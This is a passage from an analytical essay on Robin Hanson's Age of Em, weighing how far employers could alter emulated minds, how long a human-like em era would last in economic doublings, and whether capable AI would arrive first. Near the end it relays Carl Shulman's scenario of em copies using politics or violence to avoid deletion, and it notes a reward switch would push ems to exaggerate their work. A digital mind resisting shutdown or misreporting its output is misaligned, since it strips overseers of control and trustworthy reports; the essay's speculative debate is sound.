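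The challenge gives Alexander more support on desire. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether a change would be good for the person or for society, but an employer might judge it by the value of the em's work. Evolution never favoured people who cared only about somebody else's profits, so there is no reason to think that such a mind arose and failed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a mediocre mechanic who could never design a BMW could still turn one into a crude device for collecting rain. Similarly, an engineer who couldn't improve a person might be able to make her more useful to someone else. The comparison is limited, though, because a rain collector doesn't need a working engine, while an employer still needs the em's intelligence and judgement.

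Alexander's regional stimulants are harder to justify by pointing to something evolution could not do. Engineers could change a chemical signal in only one brain region and switch the change on and off by the hour, but genes can also act differently in different regions. Bostrom and colleagues warn that evolution's inability to use a particular method proves little if evolution could have reached the same result another way. If a little more dopamine in one region made people think better without drawbacks, evolution could probably have supplied it.

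None of this shows which tweaks would work. Bostrom and colleagues offer the challenge as a guide for when better evidence is missing, and trials on thousands of copies would provide much better evidence. The challenge can still suggest where those trials would succeed first. Employers would probably learn quickly how to suppress drives that helped people get food and reproduce, but they would be much slower to find ways of making an able person think better.

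### Robust to age, fragile to engineers

Diego Caleiro argued in an online discussion that brains are robust only against the kinds of trouble an animal is likely to meet, such as ageing, internal bleeding or a move to new hunting grounds. Evolution had no reason to protect them against changes that are possible only when a brain runs on a computer, and some of those changes could act on parts of the mind that have no protection at all. He suggested, for example, that a pill or two, or a very small tumour, might be enough to end Gandhi's commitment to pacifism.

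Another participant asked whether Caleiro meant that minds would be easy to modify a lot. He would say only that the usual kind of robustness would not be enough. A fragile mind is easy to change but hard to improve, so if he is right, engineers who tried to make an em a little more patient might also accidentally change her loyalties.

A small change to an unprotected setting could move an em far outside the human range, whereas Hanson expects tweaked ems to stay near it. Employers might also get many workers with strange new personalities and have to delete most of them, though Alexander expects employers to get the workers they want.

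### Choosing robot-like people

The economist Bryan Caplan also thinks that Hanson makes ems too human, but his argument hardly involves altering them. On Econlib, he asks why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If they did, he thinks most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen. In a later exchange, which Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Caplan said that at least 90% of the details are wrong if employers copy such people and treat them as slaves.

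He also claims that employers would know exactly what an em could do, because they could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see how much they achieved and demand the same of all the others. In the same post, for Econlib (2016), he adds that ems would be "bred for docility" like farm animals. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable, since their owners don't have to spend money on frightening them. In another Econlib post (2016), he mentions stories about genetically engineered slaves and calls emulation a quicker route to the same result. That comes closest to a claim about altered minds, but owners could get docile ems just by choosing whom to copy.

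In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says that after reading about the economics of slavery, he still found no reason to expect ems so docile that they lacked human-like personalities. The humble workaholics Caplan chose as workers partly support Hanson, since they have human personalities, though not typical ones. Domestic animals have also kept most of their wild ancestors' behaviours. Tom West, a reader, went further than Caplan and suggested removing an em's self-awareness while keeping her intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain responsible for self-awareness that could be removed without stopping the rest from working.

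Another reader thought such proposals wrongly assumed that intelligence is a single procedure, and that emotions and opinions are leftovers from a clumsy process of evolution that employers could remove without damaging it. If emotions and opinions are part of how people think, removing them would produce a worse worker. The objection also applies to Alexander's tweaks, which would benefit employers only if an em could do without much of what they suppress.

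Caplan and Hanson also disagree about motivation, which matters for the reward switch. Hanson argued that threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical labour, and that employers who want initiative or careful thought rely on other motives. Caplan answered that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. A reward switch might work better than fear, because a contented em would have less reason to resist. But the switch would encourage the same gaming as a badly chosen test, since an em who lived for the next burst of pleasure would have a strong reason to make her work look better than it was.

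Selection and tweaks could also add up. Suppose an employer copies someone whose devotion to work is three standard deviations above average, which is true of about one person in 740. If 30 tweaks each raised that devotion by a tenth of a standard deviation, and their effects added, the em would be six standard deviations above average, as only about one person in a billion is. These numbers are invented and the effects might not add, but Hanson's wage forecast assumes a thousand useful tweaks. An em could therefore leave the human range through changes that Hanson would individually accept as small.

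### The same brain, a different person

An em could "stay human" in two senses. She keeps human architecture if her brain has the same regions as a person's, connected in the same way and doing the same jobs. She keeps human character if she still wants, feels and notices roughly what people do.

An em's human architecture and her personality can each survive without the other. If a device replaced her visual cortex, she would lose part of that architecture, but her friends might never find out. If her employer instead suppressed her sexual desire, gave her a permanent stimulant and tied her pleasure to the number of contracts she checked, her friends would notice within a day, even though a scan might show every region and connection where it had always been.

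Opacity and tangledness protect an em's architecture much more than its character, since an engineer can weaken desire without understanding it. Human character would last mainly where it made ems more productive, or where ems had enough power to refuse the changes. The evidence on stimulants suggests it would have some protection in jobs that need hard thinking. It would have the least protection in routine work and in copies that last an hour, and the most vulnerable drives would be those that serve no purpose at work.

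Keeping the brain's architecture does at least make some changes reversible. If an employer turned these settings back after a week, the em would probably be much the same person as before. If the employer waited thirty subjective years, she would keep the memories and habits she had formed while she cared only about contracts. Turning the settings back would restore her capacity for friendship, but it would not restore the friendships she had neglected or make her the person she would otherwise have become.

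## How long would the human-like period last?

Hanson expects people to reorganize ems deeply at some point, and this might end the em era. If so, the human-like period would last about as long as the era itself. Whether that is a long time depends on whether it is measured in calendar time or in time as ems experience it.

### A year, a millennium or a dozen doublings

Hanson estimates that the era would last only a year or two of calendar time, and told MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that afterwards "something else may happen, I know not what". In that time, an em running at a thousand times human speed would live through one or two thousand years. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson writes of "several millennia", which would require somewhat faster ems or a slightly longer era.

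He prefers to measure time in economic doublings, where one doubling is the time total output takes to double. He estimates that the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population every 1,000 years and industrial output every 15 years. Each era contained between seven and ten doublings. The eras are therefore similar in length when measured in doublings, although in years foraging lasted about ten thousand times as long as industry has.

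Hanson thinks the em economy would double every month or so, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Ten more doublings would therefore take less than a year, and a year or two would allow 12 to 24. He calls such predictions "clearly fantastic" because they extend a poorly understood pattern from very few cases. The pattern is also inexact. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson dates the industrial era to the last 160 to 240 years, or 11 to 16 doublings at 15 years each, and the era is not over.

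The period's length in calendar years depends almost entirely on how quickly economic output doubles. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, quotes a slower case from Hanson's earlier work, in which output doubles every two years. At that rate, twenty doublings, more than any past era has had, would take only forty years.

Some of the disagreement about ems disappears when everyone measures time the same way. A critic who expects firms to reorganize em minds within eighteen months may sound far more radical than Hanson, but his em era might be ending by then. Redesign would prove him wrong only if it came within the economy's first few doublings. Even those would not feel fast to the ems. At a thousand times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, so a typical em would see the economy double about once in a career.

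### How much research would fit into the era?

A simple model, with invented numbers, can turn doublings into research. Suppose a fixed share of output always pays for research on redesigning ems. Research effort then doubles whenever the economy does. Total past effort doubles too, because in steady exponential growth each doubling period adds about as much effort as all the earlier periods together. If a useful deep redesign needs K times all the effort made before the era began, it will take

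n = log₂(K) doublings.

For K = 1,000, that is about 10 doublings, and for K = 1,000,000 it is about 20. At one doubling a month, someone who underestimates the problem by a factor of a thousand will be wrong about the date by only about ten months. At that rate, an era of 12 months multiplies total effort by 2¹², or about 4,000, and one of 24 months by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

Nobody knows K, and the result also depends on the other assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

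| Assumption | Doublings for K = 1,000 | Doublings for K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort doubles with the economy | 10 | 20 |
| Research's share of output falls by 10% per doubling | 12 | 24 |
| Research's share falls by 25% per doubling | 17 | 34 |
| Four times the effort achieves only twice as much | 20 | 40 |
| Past effort built up at the slower industrial pace | 17 | 27 |

Research's share of the em economy could plausibly fall as that economy grows. Hanson thinks em growth would come more from adding workers and machines than from new ideas, so innovation would matter less to ems than it does to people now. If research's share halved each time the economy doubled, research effort would not grow at all.

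Diminishing returns could delay redesign further. If a thousand researchers mostly repeat each other's failures, or if each discovery is harder than the last, it might take four times the effort to do what twice the effort would otherwise do. The number of doublings needed would then double, and a problem with K = 1,000,000 would not be solved before Hanson's era ended.

The last row corrects an error in the simple model. Before the first ems, research effort would have doubled about every 15 years, so the accumulated total would equal nearly 22 years of work at the rate reached by then. If effort then doubled every month, new work would take seven and a half months to match that total. After a year, total effort would have grown 24-fold instead of 4,000-fold, and after two years about 93,000-fold instead of 17 million-fold. On these numbers, ems would be fairly safe from redesign for most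 of the first year.

A sudden jump in effort could remove this delay. Fewer than 500 people now work directly on brain emulation, but a firm with enough hardware could copy one willing neuroscientist many thousands of times. An initial 180-fold jump, from 500 researchers to 90,000, would be enough to restore the results in the first row.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Adding researchers doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a redesign takes a hundred trials in a row, each lasting thirty subjective years so that a firm can check that a new kind of mind stays sane. At a thousand times human speed, the trials would take three calendar years, longer than the whole era.

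This limit is weaker under Hanson's own assumption that ems could run much faster at a proportional cost. At a hundred times the speed, the hundred trials would cost a hundred times as much per day but take a hundredth of the time. They would finish in eleven days for the same total cost.

Experiments that involve the outside world are harder to speed up. An em in a virtual office can live through decades in hours, but a factory needs days to make a new chip, and a human customer takes a minute to answer a question. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist similarly argues that however many cancer drugs AI invents, years of clinical trials and approvals will still hold back growth. For ems, the trials could be quick, but approval might be slow if humans had to give it.

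### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of such changes, and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson expected the first working em to set off a race to make ems cheaper. Engineers would cut corners in the emulation, check that the em stayed sane, and soon make it several orders of magnitude cheaper to run. After that, improvements would be hard to find. Some groups would try "larger reorganizations" of em minds, but the easy gains would go first and leave "harder nuts to crack later". His years in AI research made him expect the later gains to be very hard. He added that such a rich society might well achieve them, and that even faster growth might begin within a few years.

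Shulman thought the improvements could speed themselves up. His model has three quantities: s, the researcher-years already spent on improving ems; h, the available computer hardware; and e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s),

where e depends on s because past research makes ems cheaper to run. If doubling s also doubles e, total research grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it grow ten times as fast. If doubling s less than doubles e, growth gradually slows. If it more than doubles e, growth keeps accelerating until something else runs out. Shulman expected a government or firm to put so much hardware into the project that even modest returns would produce an explosion of improvement.

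Much of their argument was about whether one project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Hanson said that the leader's research would be no cheaper if it used its own ems, because it would give up the rent that other firms would pay for them. Shulman answered that if only the leader knew a cheap design, each dollar it spent on research would go much further. Whether one project could pull ahead matters a great deal for who ends up with power, but less for how long ems stay human, because millions of emulated researchers could work on redesign whether they had one employer or a thousand. A single secretive project would, however, share fewer of its results.

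How long the human-like period lasts depends more on how e responds to s, and neither man had data on that. Ems could also become cheaper without being redesigned, because an engineer might learn to run the same mind on a tenth of the hardware without learning anything about how to reorganize it.

Yudkowsky agreed that brains would be difficult to modify without superhuman intelligence, but he argued that anyone able to make an em a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so most of the savings would come from leaving things out. This answer is convincing for detail inside cells, because a firm can find that it can ignore a certain chemical without learning how planning or memory works. It becomes less convincing once the savings come from simplifying whole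 circuits, because engineers would then have to know what each circuit contributes.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the rate at which intelligence improves as the effort applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Shulman emphasizes how fast the effort would grow, and Hanson emphasizes how fast the resistance would grow. Under this formula, even an enormous research workforce could make slow progress if the resistance were high enough, but the formula doesn't settle Shulman and Hanson's dispute.

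Two reviewers of *The Age of Em* doubt that the period would last. McCluskey is least sure of the assumptions that human-level intelligence is so hard to understand that ems would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built an AI from scratch, and that ems would stay opaque for similar reasons. He also suggests that people might tweak an emulated bonobo until it was cleverer than any human. This would require brains to be only slightly more adjustable than Hanson assumes, and there would be no human mind to preserve. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, thinks the age may not last long in real time before it turns into something far more radical. He recommends looking for the smallest changes to Hanson's assumptions that would overturn the outcome, and asks what it would take to make change slow.

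### Who would pay for a better em?

The potential income from licensing better ems is a reason to expect heavy spending on research. A reader commenting under *Alexander on Age of Em* raised the example of an em that needs 10% less processing power. If the license fee were 5% of the em's wages, employers would still save money, so copies of the new em would take over the industry. The researchers would collect 5% of the industry's wages until someone found a better em, and many groups would compete for that much money.

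The argument is stronger for ems than for human workers. Em wages barely cover the cost of hardware, so no em could keep working by accepting slightly less. In a 2008 post, Shulman reached a similar conclusion from the market for hardware, where a slightly more productive type of em can pay slightly more rent, outbid the others and leave them with no hardware to run on. A company can't replace its human staff so completely in a week, because it can't make a million copies of its best new recruit.

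But a prize for cheaper ems could be won without deep redesign. If Hanson is right that engineers could make the first ems a thousand times cheaper by simplifying the emulation, that alone equals about 66 successive savings of 10%. Researchers would be foolish to attempt a dangerous reorganization of memory while such savings remained. They would have more reason to change the mind itself once the easy savings ran out, or earlier if the changes made ems better at their jobs instead of cheaper.

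The reader also assumes that the researchers could enforce their licence. In the 2008 debate, Shulman warned that intellectual property rights would be insecure, and Hanson expected information about progress to leak. A rival with a stolen copy could study it or run it. Firms that expected this would spend less on research, or keep a better em in-house and sell only its work.

### Regulators and displaced workers

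A firm that had found a better em would still have to get people to accept it. Hanson wrote in 2008 that the first ems might need months or years to win regulatory approval, and that customers would also need time to reorganize their workplaces. He was writing about the first ems, but redesigned ones might well face more suspicion. In an economy that doubles every month, output would grow 64-fold during a six-month review. If the em era were short, two such reviews could take up all of it.

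Both men also gave reasons to doubt that rules would hold for long. Shulman pointed out that ems could write music, books and games and sell them online across borders without telling buyers who had made them. Hanson thought that, without draconian worldwide enforcement, a ban on cheap ems would create a "sprawling, unruly black market". Regulators could also be ems, and a review that felt to them like a year might then take nine hours of ordinary time.

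Resistance from other ems might be harder to overcome. In Shulman's example, a Google server farm runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all specialized in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and an em called Bob who knows the new one can do the work for less. The Alices know that Google is about to evict them, which for most of them means death. Shulman asks whether they would comply or use politics and violence to survive, perhaps with allies among the many other ems who expect the same treatment.

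Shulman meant this as a warning about the safety of human property, but it also applies to redesign. Every existing em would have a reason to oppose a new kind of mind that could do all their jobs. If the ems won, they might use the law to prolong the human-like period long after engineers knew how to end it. If the owners won by controlling the ems' motives, they would already have changed human character.

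### Would other AI be less than halfway there?

Hanson's timetable also depends on his assumption that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive. Shulman questioned this in 2008, asking Hanson to imagine a million emulated researchers running at a thousand times human speed, with working brains to experiment on. In a month they would do about 83 million researcher-years of work. Shulman asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI by hand. Hanson replied that his scenario left out other forms of machine intelligence, which would need a separate discussion.

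He later explained on Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing* why he made this assumption. At the past rate of progress, he said, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to match humans in all areas, while ems might arrive within about a century. If ems took the full century, AI would by then have made between a quarter and a half of the remaining progress.

This leaves 100 to 300 years of progress at the old rate. If each economic doubling brings roughly the same amount of progress in AI, and each now takes 15 years, the rest would take between 7 and 20 doublings. An em economy that doubles every month would complete them in 7 to 20 months. So Hanson can consistently say that the em economy would double many times before human-level AI appeared, and that the era would last only a year or two. But the era could end with AI replacing ems before anyone had redesigned them.

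Hanson has since mentioned shorter times. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he wrote that human-level AI probably won't arrive until 2150. He recalled that impressive demonstrations persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research in the 1980s, and that similar ones have appeared every decade since 1950. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed the possibility of full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years, and of a centuries-long pause in innovation that could also delay ems.

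These dates leave much less room for an em era. If ems arrived in 2120 and AI was due in 2150, the remaining 30 years of progress would amount to two doublings, which an em economy would complete in two months. If AI needed only 60 to 90 years and ems took a century, AI would come first. For a substantial em era, ems would have to arrive decades earlier than Hanson's outer limit.

The evidence from 2026 makes that order harder to defend. METR, an organization that tests AI models, times tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this length at under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In May, METR added an Anthropic model with an estimate of at least 16 hours, about the most its tasks can measure reliably. The August podcast episode *What the hell happened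 with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from 80,000 Hours, discusses METR's results alongside a breakthrough in mathematics and rapidly rising AI revenue. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a demonstration because customers are paying for the work.

The same episode covers AI's continuing trouble with running a business and gives four reasons why human-level AI could still be far off. Long tasks with clear answers are only part of human ability, and there is no agreed way to measure "halfway". Still, AI now does a good deal of paid intellectual work, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. On this evidence, capable AI will probably arrive well before ems and may help build them.

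### If capable AI comes first

AI could begin analysing ems on the day they first ran, or while engineers were still building them. In Hanson's scenario, the first ems are opaque and a human-sized research community starts to study them. With capable AI, the research effort could be enormous from the start. AI analysts would lack the source code and automatic checks that helped an AI model rewrite Bun, but they could design experiments, compare thousands of scans and propose explanations faster than any human laboratory could. In the simple model, much of the factor K might already have been achieved before the era began.

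AI could also remove the demand for ems. In Hanson's scenario, the economy grows because employers want millions of copies of good workers. If AI did the same jobs more cheaply, few employers would want ems, and the em population would not double every month. In his review, Sandberg attributes explosive growth to copyable workers, whether they are ems or AI, so the economy might still double very quickly with hardly any ems in it.

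This would remove most of the pressure to redesign ems and most of the reason to make them. The 10% saving that wins an industry in the reader's argument would be worth little if there were no em industry. People might still make ems for other purposes, such as studying the brain or living on after their bodies died. Someone who had herself emulated to survive would probably want to remain the same person, and nobody would need to redesign her to be more productive.

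In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the opposite order, in which AI comes first, and notes that a world that developed ems first would still face a later transition to AI. With AI first, there might never be an age of em in Hanson's sense, only a small number of emulated people in an economy run by other minds, which might be able to redesign them at any time. How long the ems stayed human would then depend less on how tangled their brains were than on who had the right to change them and who paid for the computers they ran on.
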